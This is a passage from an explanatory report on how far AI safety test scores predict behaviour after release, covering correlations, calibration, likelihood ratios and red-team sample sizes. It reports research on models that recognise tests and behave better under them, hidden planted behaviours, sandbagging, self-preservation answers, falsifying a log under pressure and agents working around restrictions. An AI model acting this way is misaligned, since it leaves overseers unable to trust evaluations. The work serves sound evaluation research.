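Sampling noise is only one source of unreliability. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, first directly and then inside three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 responses. A scaffold is software that manages a model's work, for example by splitting up a task or having a second copy of the model criticise the answer.

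In a smaller experiment, five of the models answered 220 questions twice, once as multiple choice and once with the options removed. On questions about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the share of independent answers rose from 33.7% with options to 53.3% without. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 42.1% to 75.0%, while GPT-5.2 rose only from 57.1% to 60.0%. Removing the options therefore changed the best-scoring model from GPT-5.2 to Opus. Software extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open ones, so differences in scoring, as well as in the models' behavior, could explain the gap.

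As with OpenAI's coding agents, prediction suffers because the gap between the two formats' scores differs from model to model. Across the five models, scores in the two formats correlate at about 0.71 for sycophancy and 0.31 for a social bias benchmark. Five models are too few to establish either figure, but with correlations of this size, a change of format could easily change how models rank.

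Two of the three scaffolds changed average safety by less than two percentage points. The third, called map-reduce, breaks a question into parts, sends each part to the model in a separate call, and combines the results. It lowered measured safety by 7.3 points on average. On sycophancy, Opus lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. Of the five models with complete results, Llama 4 had the lowest overall score when prompted directly and the second highest under map-reduce.

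Part of the loss occurred because map-reduce usually dropped the multiple-choice options before passing the parts on. Putting them back recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4. Gringras also describes a scoring bug that counted the pronoun "I" in a long answer as a choice of option I. Fixing it shrank the gap between two agent frameworks on a test of factual recall from 48 points to 15.

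Gringras then estimated how reliable a model's average safety score would be if the benchmarks and scaffolds were swapped for others of the same kind. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a wide interval of 0 to 0.88 because only five models had complete data. The largest share of the variation, about 59%, came from different benchmarks favouring different models. Going from four benchmarks and four setups to 12 benchmarks and eight setups would raise the estimated reliability to 0.51. If the true ρ were 0.4, the observed correlation would then rise from 0.20 to 0.29.

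Opus 4.6 was both one of the tested models and the main tool for building the test software. Gringras asks for a replication by a team that uses a different model. The study also covers only fairly mild faults, so it can't show whether tests for deception or weapons knowledge depend on format to the same degree.

### Combining several tests

Averaging different tests can do what lengthening one test can't, because their proxy errors may partly cancel. Suppose each of k standardised tests has predictive strength ρ and every pair of tests has correlation c. The average still has covariance ρ with the outcome, but its variance is only (1 + (k − 1)c)/k. Dividing the covariance by the square root of that variance gives

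strength of the average = ρ × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c))

Ten tests with ρ = 0.3 each reach a combined strength of 0.57 if c = 0.2, but only 0.38 if c = 0.6. As the number of tests grows, the combined strength approaches ρ/√c. At c = 0.6, three tests already give 0.35, and a thousand would give only 0.39.

How much real safety tests overlap depends heavily on which ones a developer picks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between their factors for refusal and context-dependent harm, and 0.01 between refusal and truthfulness. If a test of each factor had ρ = 0.3, adding a contextual-harm test to a refusal test would raise the combined strength to 0.33, and adding a truthfulness test instead would raise it to 0.42.

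In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, the median correlation between agent benchmarks was 0.22. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared 12 models on four benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks agreed on which models were safer. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) studied 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same concept ranked models fairly consistently for capability concepts but not for safety concepts.

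Averaging tests with low overlap helps only if each test predicts the outcome in question. A truthfulness test, for example, may not predict harassment. Averaging a test that has ρ = 0.3 with an unrelated one that has ρ = 0 lowers the strength from 0.30 to 0.21. Tests with low overlap also can't all be strong predictors of the same outcome, because their average can't have a correlation above 1 with it. In a large set of tests that all have the same ρ and whose correlations with each other are all 0.22, ρ can't exceed √0.22, or 0.47. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* doesn't treat weak agreement as proof of bad design, since a concept such as safety may have several separate parts. If it does, a developer has to decide which part it is trying to predict before averaging the tests.

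A regression could estimate how much more weight to give better tests, if there were data on enough past models. With only six models and five tests, a regression can normally fit any set of outcomes perfectly, even random ones. Until there is far more data, it is safer to choose a few relevant tests and weight them equally.

### Keeping a record of forecasts

More data will accumulate only if developers record their predictions and later compare them with what happened. *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post by Chan for the research organisation GovAI, proposes using such predictions to test developers. In its main example, a regulator takes the evaluations a developer has submitted and builds a more varied set on the same type of task. The developer receives a detailed description of the new set but can't run it, and predicts whether the model will succeed at each task. The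 regulator then runs the tests and grades the predictions. If the predictions are little better than chance, the regulator might ask for more testing, require closer monitoring or block the release.

These predictions are about further tests, not behaviour after release, so a good grade is only indirect evidence about ρ. Chan assumes that a developer that can't predict a second set of tests probably can't predict real use either. It is less certain that a developer that can predict the second set can also predict real use, because both sets may share the same proxy error. Chan also concedes that running the wider set of tests without any predictions might be just as reassuring, and that all developers may be equally bad at predicting, in which case a regulator would learn little from grading them individually.

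Forecasts of real misbehaviour rates, like those OpenAI registered for GPT-5.4, avoid the indirect step. Each release adds one more model to the comparison for every kind of misbehaviour the developer tracks, including those where its test failed.

Grading forecasts requires a baseline. Chan suggests a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used in training. For deployment rates, the no-change forecast is a natural control, and a demanding one, since simulation did not beat it overall. Chan adds that underestimating a danger is usually worse than overestimating it, so a regulator may want to penalise underestimates more heavily. Developers could then protect their grade by always overestimating harm. To counter this, Chan suggests also grading the reasoning behind each prediction, or looking for consistent overestimates across many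 predictions and penalising those too.

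## When does the rule give the wrong answer?

A record of past forecasts can supply a value for ρ, but a developer that applies this value to a new model makes five assumptions:

- The model belongs to the reference class.
- Outcomes rise with scores in a roughly straight line.
- Outcomes scatter around that line by about the same amount at every score.
- The relationship hasn't changed since the developer measured it.
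- The prior doesn't already include the score.

Some failures of these assumptions only bias the estimate, and a developer who knows the size of the bias can correct for it. Others remove the correlation between the score and deployment risk, and adjusting the score can't restore it.

### A constant gap and a lost correlation

Models can behave differently in a test than in use, as OpenAI's coding agents did, but this gap weakens the correlation only if its size varies between models. Suppose a test would have ρ = 0.4 if every model had the same gap. If the gaps instead vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome, with the same standard deviation the scores would otherwise have, the variance of the scores doubles and ρ falls to 0.4/√2, or 0.28. If the standard deviation of the gaps is twice as large, ρ falls to 0.18.

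Calibration also can't restore the correct order of the models if the test has scrambled it. Williams and colleagues fitted a line to convert test results into real rates. Its constant, β, corrects a test that overstates every model's rate by the same factor, and its slope, α, corrects a test that exaggerates the differences between models. Williams and colleagues suspect that their simulation had a fixed bias, which calibration should be able to correct. Such a bias would help explain why the simulation did worse than a no-change forecast where rates barely moved.

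Either problem can develop over time. Bharadwaj summarises work by the UK's AI Security Institute and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. They found that newer open-weight models, which anyone can download, more often write in their reasoning that they are being tested, and that this inflates their measured safety.

Suppose newer models recognise tests and therefore score half a standard deviation better on average without behaving any better in use. A model with z = −1 compared with older models then has z = −0.5 compared with its contemporaries. At ρ = 0.3, its risk estimate should fall by 0.15 standard deviations instead of 0.3. Updating the class average corrects the error. If recognising tests helps some new models a great deal and others not at all, ρ has fallen too, and the developer has to measure it again.

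### Perfect scores and unequal scatter

A failure rate can't go below zero, so the straight line has to end somewhere. Every model reached that limit on OpenAI's extremism prompts.

Suppose a harder version of a test would produce normally distributed scores with ρ = 0.3, but the actual test gives a perfect result to the better half of all models. Those models would average 0.80 standard deviations better than the mean on the harder version, so a perfect result lowers the estimate by 0.24 standard deviations. If 90% of models get a perfect result, it lowers the estimate by only 0.06, while anything less than a perfect result raises it by 0.53.

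*Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about themselves, found that the safest leading models often varied too little on public evaluations to measure. The researchers also couldn't rule out that these models scored near the floor because they recognised the tests.

When outcomes vary more at some scores than at others, the rule can still give the right best estimate of the outcome but the wrong probability of harm. In the earlier example of a 1% risk, outcomes had a remaining standard deviation of 0.954 at every score, and a better-than-average score of z = −1 lowered the risk to 0.30%. Suppose instead that the remaining standard deviation is 1.2 for models that score better than average and 0.62 for the rest, which gives the same variance overall. With the same threshold for harm, the probability at z = −1 is 1.4%, nearly five times as high. Outcomes could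 vary more among models with good scores if some of those models are safe and others only behave well in tests.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The ρ × z rule counts the score twice if the prior already reflects it. Suppose an expert reads a model's test results and lowers her estimate of its misbehaviour rate from 10 to 5 per 100,000 responses. If a colleague takes her estimate as the prior and applies the rule to the same score, the estimate falls to 2.5 without any new evidence.

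Overlapping tests cause a milder version of this error. Suppose a model scores z = −1 on each of two tests, both with ρ = 0.3. The tests have a correlation of 0.65 with each other, like the factors for refusal and context-dependent harm in the study of 192 models. Adding the two shifts gives −0.6, but the correct shift is −0.6/(1 + 0.65), or −0.36, because much of the second score repeats the first.

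A prior based on the last model's real misbehaviour rate includes some of the evidence in the new model's score. If both models score well because they had the same safety training, the rate already reflects that training. The developer should then update on the change in score since the last model, with a slope estimated from past changes.

### Choosing a model by its score

A developer may train ten candidate models and release the one with the best score. If the ten are independent draws from the reference class and scores are normally distributed, the released model's expected score is about 1.54 standard deviations better than the mean. At ρ = 0.3, its expected outcome is about 0.46 standard deviations better than the mean.

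The estimate needs no further discount for selection, because the developer picked the winner by its score alone. The winner is therefore like any other model with the same score, and the ρ × z rule already allows for the luck that such a score usually involves.

Someone who took the winning score at face value would expect an outcome 1.54 standard deviations better than average, and the actual outcome would fall short of that by 1.08 standard deviations. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the problem is the naive estimate of the choice's value, not the choice itself. In the comments, its author agrees that the mathematics resembles that of the winner's curse, in which the lowest bidder for a contract has probably underestimated the cost.

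*Optimizer's curse*, a reference page, reproduces an illustration by James Smith and Robert Winkler, who introduced the term. An analyst estimates the value of three alternatives, each truly worth zero, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The alternative with the highest estimate will appear to be worth 0.85 on average. In a correction to their original paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm that the expected disappointment, the average amount by which the chosen alternative falls short of its estimate, shrinks as the true values move further apart.

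The example also shows when the calculation for ten candidates would fail. Ten versions saved during a single training run may behave almost identically in use, in which case the one with the best score will be hardly any safer than the others. The ρ in the calculation has to describe differences between the candidates, and for near-copies it could be close to zero.

Choosing among tests is more misleading than choosing among models. Suppose a developer runs ten tests on one model, each with ρ = 0.3 and independent errors, and publishes only the best result. If the model's outcome is exactly average, its best score will typically be about −1.47. A reader who applied the rule to that score would lower the estimate by 0.44 standard deviations, even though the model is no better than average. The rule fails here because it assumes that the developer would have published the score whatever it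 was.

### Training on the test

Unlike selecting among models, training a model on the test changes the model, and may improve its score without improving its behaviour in deployment. For example, a model could learn to refuse requests worded like the test's prompts but still answer the same requests when they are worded differently.

Suppose training on the test raises scores but has no effect on outcomes. The effect on ρ depends on how much the gains vary between models. If every model gains two standard deviations, only the average score changes, so ρ stays the same and updating the average removes the error. If the gains vary as much as the original scores did and are unrelated to both those scores and the outcome, ρ falls from 0.3 to 0.21.

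The correlation can disappear if developers work hardest on the models with the worst problems. Suppose that for each standard deviation by which a model's real behaviour is worse than average, extra training improves its score by 0.3 standard deviations. In standard units, the covariance between score and outcome then falls from 0.3 to 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.

Training can also produce real improvement, and it's impossible to tell from the score alone which has happened. OpenAI gives an example in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). In one test, an agent records readings that exceed a required limit and comes under pressure to falsify the log. The rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% late in capabilities training to 0.7% in the released o3 model, after safety training. The share of samples with reasoning about grading or oversight also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%.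 OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model learned to act well for the right reasons or not to write such reasoning down.

Some evidence suggests that improving a model's results on a test can make it safer in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that improving on tests built from a long-running model's failures led to safer behaviour in production. The post gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because the tests came from real failures. A developer could check it by keeping some incidents out of training and testing the model on them.

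### A rare kind of model that recognises the test

Suppose 2% of models behave well in tests because they recognise that they are being tested, but behave badly after deployment. These models' scores average z = −1 and the other models' scores average 0, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups.

Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a model with a particular score belongs to the rare kind. A score of z is exp(−z − ½) times as probable for the rare kind as for an ordinary model. At z = −1 this likelihood ratio is 1.65, and multiplying the prior odds of 2 to 98 by it raises the probability from 2% to about 3.3%. At z = −2 the ratio is 4.48 and the probability is about 8.4%.

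These probabilities are still low, but models of the rare kind can account for most of the risk. The next table assumes that ordinary models have a 1% prior probability of causing serious harm, adjusted for the score as in the earlier threshold example at ρ = 0.3. It assumes that models of the rare kind have a 50% probability, whatever their score.

| Score, z | Probability of the rare kind | Probability of harm if ordinary | Overall probability of harm |
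|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| +1 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| 0 | 1.2% | 0.74% | 1.3% |
| −1 | 3.3% | 0.30% | 1.9% |
| −2 | 8.4% | 0.11% | 4.3% |

In the table, risk is lowest at an average score. A score of z = −1 leaves the risk almost where it started, and a score of z = −2 more than doubles it. The relationship between score and risk is now a curve that turns back up for better-than-average scores, rather than a line.

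A developer probably wouldn't notice this in its own data. A record of 30 past models has a 55% chance of containing none of the rare kind, and the remaining models would show an ordinary correlation of 0.3.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions, and nobody knows whether 2% is the right proportion. The rare kind must also do better than ordinary models on the test, because if both kinds had the same distribution of scores, no score would change the 2%. The rare kind must also be far more dangerous in use. If its probability of harm were 5% instead of 50%, the overall risk would be 1.1% before the test, 0.45% after a score of z = −1 and 0.52% after z = −2. A good score would then be reassuring, although z = −2 would be no better than z = −1.

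### Does recognising a test improve behaviour?

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between a model recognising a test, saying so, and behaving differently because of it. Only the change in behaviour affects the score, and a model can recognise a test and say so without behaving differently.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Hobbhahn describes in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, provide some of the best evidence that a model's behavior can depend on whether it thinks it is being tested. When researchers suppressed patterns in the model's internal activity that were associated with fake or suspicious content, the model misbehaved more and was less likely to mention being tested.

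As with OpenAI's coding agents, the effect may depend on what the model thinks the test is for. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) gave Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, 55 harmful requests that were especially likely to make it mention a test, and collected 500 responses to each. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when its reasoning mentioned a test of its abilities, and 79.8% when its reasoning mentioned a test of its safety.

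These are correlations, and they could arise because some requests both look more like safety tests and are easier to refuse. Zhuang and Aranguri tested for causation by inserting sentences about testing into the model's reasoning. The insertions changed how often the model complied, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect, so the experiment doesn't settle the causal question.

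In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) varied how the prompt described the situation. On average, 35 open-weight models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, which is the effect people worry about. But it fell slightly further, to 12.2%, when the prompt said that the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points.

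The last result fits the explanation in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) that a model may refuse a request because it detects a safety test, or comply because it treats the request as having no real consequences.

We can't identify the dangerous kind of model by how well it spots tests, either. Nayan and colleagues compared several measures of awareness and its effects across models, and only one of 15 correlations was significant. That one is a reason for some concern, because detecting tests had a correlation of −0.79 with resisting changes in framing, which suggests that the models that were better at detection were also more easily swayed by framing.

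OpenAI's study of o3 found that the model became more aware of being tested as training for capabilities went on. The share of its responses to alignment tests that mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, but the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed similarly high in many of the tests.

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing awareness in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B hardly changed its rate of self-preserving answers. Increasing awareness cut the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. So awareness can improve this model's score, but it apparently contributed little to the original score.

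The same study couldn't determine whether Claude Haiku 4.5 lacked a tendency toward self-preservation or hid it, because the researchers couldn't manipulate the model's internal activity. The model's self-preservation rate was only 12.7%, but it mentioned being tested in 42.6% of its responses.

Most of these experiments show that awareness can change a score, but none shows what proportion of models are dangerous in use and safe only in tests, which the two-kinds calculation requires. They are better evidence for lowering ρ than for treating good scores as a bad sign.

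### Systems unlike those in the record

Every number in the rule describes the reference class, so the rule can fail when a new system works differently from the models in that class. Many safety tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that the answers are a poor guide to what the same model does as an agent, when software lets it use tools and act.

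In one of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's examples, evaluators tell a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent in that position would see a fire safety policy, a list of files, an email about an upgrade and chat messages about lunch. It would have to work out that the upgrade meant its replacement and that the files made copying possible. It could also do much more than choose between two answers, and it would see the results of each action before deciding on the next. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that their evidence is preliminary and that the question is still open. Until someone measures the correlation ρ for agents, a value measured on chat models is only a guess at it.

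Longer tasks can bring in a cause of harm that older models lacked. OpenAI reports that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, whereas its long-running model often kept looking for a way around it. If all the earlier models gave up quickly, a correlation measured on them can't reflect how persistence affects harm. Williams and colleagues similarly warn that their forecasts' good results across four similar ChatGPT models aren't evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

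If a model learned during deployment, the model people used would differ from the one that was tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that keeps updating itself from its users' reactions. Some users object when it refuses a request, many of them for legitimate reasons. The assistant gradually learns to refuse less, even though no one is attacking it.

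If all such assistants drifted by the same amount, a developer could add that amount to its forecast. Drift that varied between assistants would lower ρ, as any other imperfect link between score and harm does.

The Initiative suggests limiting how far a system may drift from its tested state and automatically retesting it if it exceeds that limit. It also warns that a continually tested system might learn from the tests, which would be another form of training on the test. In January 2026, it judged that leading models did not yet learn from users in this way at scale.

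### Whether to use the score anyway

A developer can still apply the rule cautiously to an unfamiliar system. Suppose the developer takes ρ = 0.3 from older models but isn't sure the correlation still holds. If it does, multiplying the score by 0.3 lowers the average squared error by 9%, compared with ignoring the score. If the true correlation is now zero, the same multiplier raises the error by 9%. Using the score therefore lowers the expected squared error if the old correlation is more likely than not to hold.

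Halving the multiplier to 0.15 makes a better bet. It lowers the error by 6.8% if the old correlation holds and raises it by only 2.3% if the correlation has vanished, so the chance of its holding needs to be only one in four. (This treats underestimates and overestimates of risk as equally bad.)

The prior should also be wider, because the developer knows less about how often the new kind of system misbehaves on average. In the earlier example, where the median rate is 10 per 100,000 responses, a score of z = −1 at ρ = 0.3 lowers the chance of a rate above 1,000 per 100,000 from 2.3% to 0.8%.

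Suppose the class average for the unfamiliar system is itself uncertain by a factor of ten. The standard deviation on the log scale grows from 1 to 1.41, and the chance of a rate above 1,000 is 7.9% before any testing. If the score has a correlation of 0.15 with this more uncertain outcome, a score of z = −1 lowers the chance to 5.7%. The good score is still useful, but the estimated risk remains higher than it was for a familiar system before testing.

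The case for treating the score as uninformative is strongest for AI systems that might cause severe harm on their own initiative. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test can show a model has a dangerous ability, but that failing to find the ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of a class of software vulnerabilities. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them in repeated attempts.

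They think tests can in principle assess the risk of people misusing a model, provided the testers are better than attackers at drawing out its abilities. A misaligned model is harder to assess because it might use abilities the testers never found, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. Testers can reveal bad intentions by putting the model in a situation where it could apparently cause harm unobserved, but it might behave well there only because it recognised the test.

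These are strong arguments against treating a good score as proof of safety, but they don't show that the score is uninformative, which would require the multiplier to be exactly zero. The two-kinds calculation does show that the right multiplier could be close to zero or even have the opposite sign, and for severe autonomous harm there are no past outcomes to rule this out. A developer has much better grounds for applying a reduced ρ to everyday misbehaviour in a familiar product, where it can soon check the forecast. For severe autonomous harm, it would be safer to raise the estimate after a bad score and leave it almost unchanged after a good one.

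## What does a clean result say about rare, severe failures?

We can only calculate a correlation between test scores and outcomes from outcomes that have already happened. Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked in GPT-5.4, even the rarest appeared about twice in every 100,000 responses, which is often enough to compare models. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is about 200 times rarer. A sample of several hundred thousand conversations from each of four models would probably contain no cases, so we couldn't calculate a correlation between that failure and test scores.

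Borrowing ρ from common misbehaviour assumes that common and catastrophic failures have similar causes, which may not be true. A model that learns to overstate its certainty less often may be just as likely to sabotage its developer's monitoring. The agreement that Sheahan and Carroll found between everyday chats and Petri's tests suggests a link but doesn't establish one.

Tests for severe failures also tend to give a pass or a fail, so there is no z to put into the threshold formula for continuous scores. The likelihood ratio is the right tool for these results.

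### Updating on a pass or a fail

Recall is the probability that an evaluation flags a model that has the fault. The false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags a model that doesn't. The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability if the model has the fault, divided by its probability if the model doesn't. By Bayes' theorem,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is (1 − recall)/(1 − false-alarm rate) for a pass, and recall/false-alarm rate for a fail.

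Suppose a model has a 5% prior probability of a dangerous fault (odds of 5 to 95), and an evaluation flags 60% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 and lowers the probability of a fault to about 2.3%. A fail has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.1 = 6 and raises it to 24%.

Counting gives the same figures. Of 1,000 such models, 50 have the fault, and the evaluation flags 30 of them and passes 20. It also flags 95 of the 950 sound models and passes 855. So 20 of the 875 models it passes have the fault, as do 30 of the 125 it flags.

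| Recall (10% false alarms) | Risk after a pass | Risk after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 3.9% | 14% |
| 60% | 2.3% | 24% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 32% |
| 99% | 0.06% | 34% |

A pass should lower the risk estimate only a little unless the evaluation has high recall. At 30% recall, a pass lowers the estimate by only about a fifth. At 10%, the evaluation flags faulty and sound models equally often, so a pass shouldn't change the estimate. The risk after a pass is roughly proportional to the share of faults the evaluation misses, so raising recall from 90% to 95% roughly halves the remaining risk.

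The false-alarm rate hardly affects how much a pass lowers the estimated risk. At 60% recall, cutting the rate from 10% to 1% lowers the estimate after a pass only from 2.3% to 2.1%, although it raises the estimate after a fail from 24% to 76%.

A second clean result would lower the estimated risk to about 1.0% if the two runs missed faults independently. They probably wouldn't, because whatever hid a fault the first time is likely to hide it again.

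### Measuring recall with planted faults

To measure recall, testers need models they know to be faulty. They usually train a fault into a model, then ask auditors to find it. The share of planted faults that the auditors find is the estimated recall. Testers can also mix in sound models to measure the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound models that the auditors wrongly flag.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent with a set of auditing tools could uncover hidden behaviours in 56 models built for the study. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and doesn't admit to it when asked directly. The agent's success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the models. Models that learned the behaviour from demonstrations were harder to audit than those that learned it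 from synthetic documents, and models better trained not to confess were also harder to audit.

This makes it hard to apply the measured recall to a real model. If recall depends on which of two artificial methods planted the fault, it may well differ again for a fault that arises by accident in ordinary training. Testers can also plant only faults they have thought of. Suppose an audit finds 90% of planted faults, but only half of natural faults resemble them, and it finds 30% of the rest. Its recall on natural faults is then 60%, and a pass leaves a risk of 2.3% instead of the 0.6% implied by 90% recall.

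The number of planted faults matters too. An audit that finds all 20 could still have a true recall as low as 86%, at the 95% confidence level.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses "positive control" to mean a reference model known to have a dangerous capability. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests catch them, and without that figure nobody can tell how much evidence a clean result provides. Even a published figure would overstate the tests' chance of catching a model that behaves well because it recognizes when it is being tested, if the reference model doesn't do the same.

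### No failures in n trials

A clean test also puts an upper bound on how often a model fails. If each trial independently has a probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound. This bound is about 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

With no failures in 10,000 trials, the bound is 3 in 10,000. Over 100 million conversations, that allows 30,000 failures.

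This is an upper bound, and the true number could be zero. But a test of this size can hardly distinguish a failure rate of zero from other low rates. A model that fails once in a million conversations would pass it 99% of the time, then fail about 100 times in 100 million conversations. Lowering the bound to three failures in 100 million conversations would take 100 million clean trials.

The rule also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only 60% of them, the bound rises to 5/n, or 50,000 failures in the example.

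The formula also assumes that trials are independent, but test prompts seldom are, because developers often write many variations on a few templates. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics. With n prompts, m per template, and a correlation of r between results from the same template, the effective number of trials is n/(1 + (m − 1)r). For 25 prompts per template and r = 0.1, 10,000 prompts are equivalent to about 2,900 independent trials, and the bound rises to roughly 100,000 failures. Kaur warns that using the reduced number in the formula gives only an approximation.

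Published results don't always make clear what counts as a trial. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. That implies a rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. However, Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt. It didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, which is the number that matters for deployment because users receive individual responses.

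### What the ChatGPT audit could rule out

Williams and colleagues applied similar reasoning to misbehaviour that nobody had thought to test for. After the release of GPT-5.4, they ran an automated audit of about 700,000 real responses for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none.

They had specified in advance how to calculate what such a result would rule out. They assumed that the audit would find any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times, and that there were no more than ten new kinds. They accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them, or 0.5% for each kind. A misbehaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would appear 20 times on average in 700,000 responses, and would have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. So the audit could rule out only new misbehaviours more frequent than roughly 3 per 100,000. One just below that rate would occur nearly 3,000 times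 in 100 million responses.

The assumption of perfect recall is hard to check. The only evidence for it is the retrospective detection of calculator hacking. If the audit had a 60% chance of recognising a new fault from ten or more examples, it would miss the fault at least 40% of the time, however many responses it covered.

Recall hardly matters for a much rarer failure, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million responses has a 93% chance of not appearing in the sample.

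### What a red-team test must establish

Kaur sets three conditions for using a test result to predict behaviour in deployment. The test must be large enough to separate real differences from sampling noise. Its prompts must represent those the model will receive in deployment. Passing must also reflect a general tendency to avoid harm, so that a model that refuses a request still refuses it when it is rephrased in the past tense, translated into another language or made part of a role-play.

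Many tests are too small to meet the first condition when they are used to compare models. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference. Kaur calculated the power of eight widely used test sets to distinguish a model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts from one that does so for 0.5%. Power was 59.3% for the largest set, SafetyBench (2,100 prompts), 22.6% for AdvBench (520 prompts) and 14.9% for XSTest (250 prompts). Reaching the conventional 80% would take about 3,679 prompts for each model.

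These figures depend on the harm rates Kaur assumed. At a rate of 8%, half of the test sets had enough statistical power. The figures also reflect the size of the sets more than their quality. XSTest's 250 prompts, for instance, are safe requests used to measure whether a model refuses too much.

Showing that a single model's harm rate is low takes fewer prompts. A model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of giving none across 299 prompts, and seven of the eight sets have at least that many. For a harm rate of 0.1%, the same standard requires 2,995 prompts, which is more than any of the sets has. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would get a clean result on AdvBench 59.4% of the time.

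Kaur also expresses clean results as likelihood ratios, comparing a dangerous model with an acceptable one that fails half as often. The last column of this table shows the earlier 5% prior updated by those ratios.

| Failure rate of the dangerous model | Likelihood ratio of no failures in 520 prompts | Risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 3.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 4.9% |
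| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | 5.0% |

The same clean result is strong evidence against a common failure and almost no evidence against a rare one. To reduce the odds that a model has a given failure tenfold, a developer would need 458 clean prompts if the failure occurs on 1 in 100 prompts, and 460,514 if it occurs on 1 in 100,000.

A single failure can lower the estimated risk when failures are common. If the dangerous model fails on 1 in 100 prompts, it would fail on about five of the 520 on average and the acceptable model on between two and three, so one failure favours the acceptable model. If the dangerous model's rate is 1 in 1,000, one failure has a likelihood ratio of 1.54 and raises a 5% risk to about 7.5%.

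Skilled red-teaming can be much more efficient than a fixed set of prompts. Kaur gives the hypothetical example of a campaign that finds harm in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign is then as informative as roughly 4,400 clean prompts at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the same team also broke 85% of acceptable models, its failure to break a new one would lower a 5% risk only to 3.4%. A high attack success rate is therefore not enough to make a clean result reassuring. Kaur doesn't claim that any real red team achieves these rates. Kaur also warns that a campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert tries 100 prompts, each based on the response to the last.

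On the second condition, Kaur compared AdvBench and another test set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This is expected of tests designed to provoke harm, and the prompts may be much closer to what real attackers ask, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attackers' requests to compare them with. Without reason to think the prompts resemble real use, a clean result on any number of them puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment.

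Kaur concludes that a clean result on a test limited to 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds of danger for failures rarer than about 1.4 per 100,000. For those risks, Kaur thinks developers should stop enlarging their benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. The limit applies to tests that register a failure only when it happens, but researchers have also found ways to measure how close a model comes to failing.

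### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone prompts

A prompt that gets a safe answer nearly every time may still get a harmful one occasionally. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to forecast failures that never occurred during testing. Their method has six steps:

1. Draw test queries from the same source as the queries the model will receive in deployment.
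2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a single response to it shows the behaviour.
3. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
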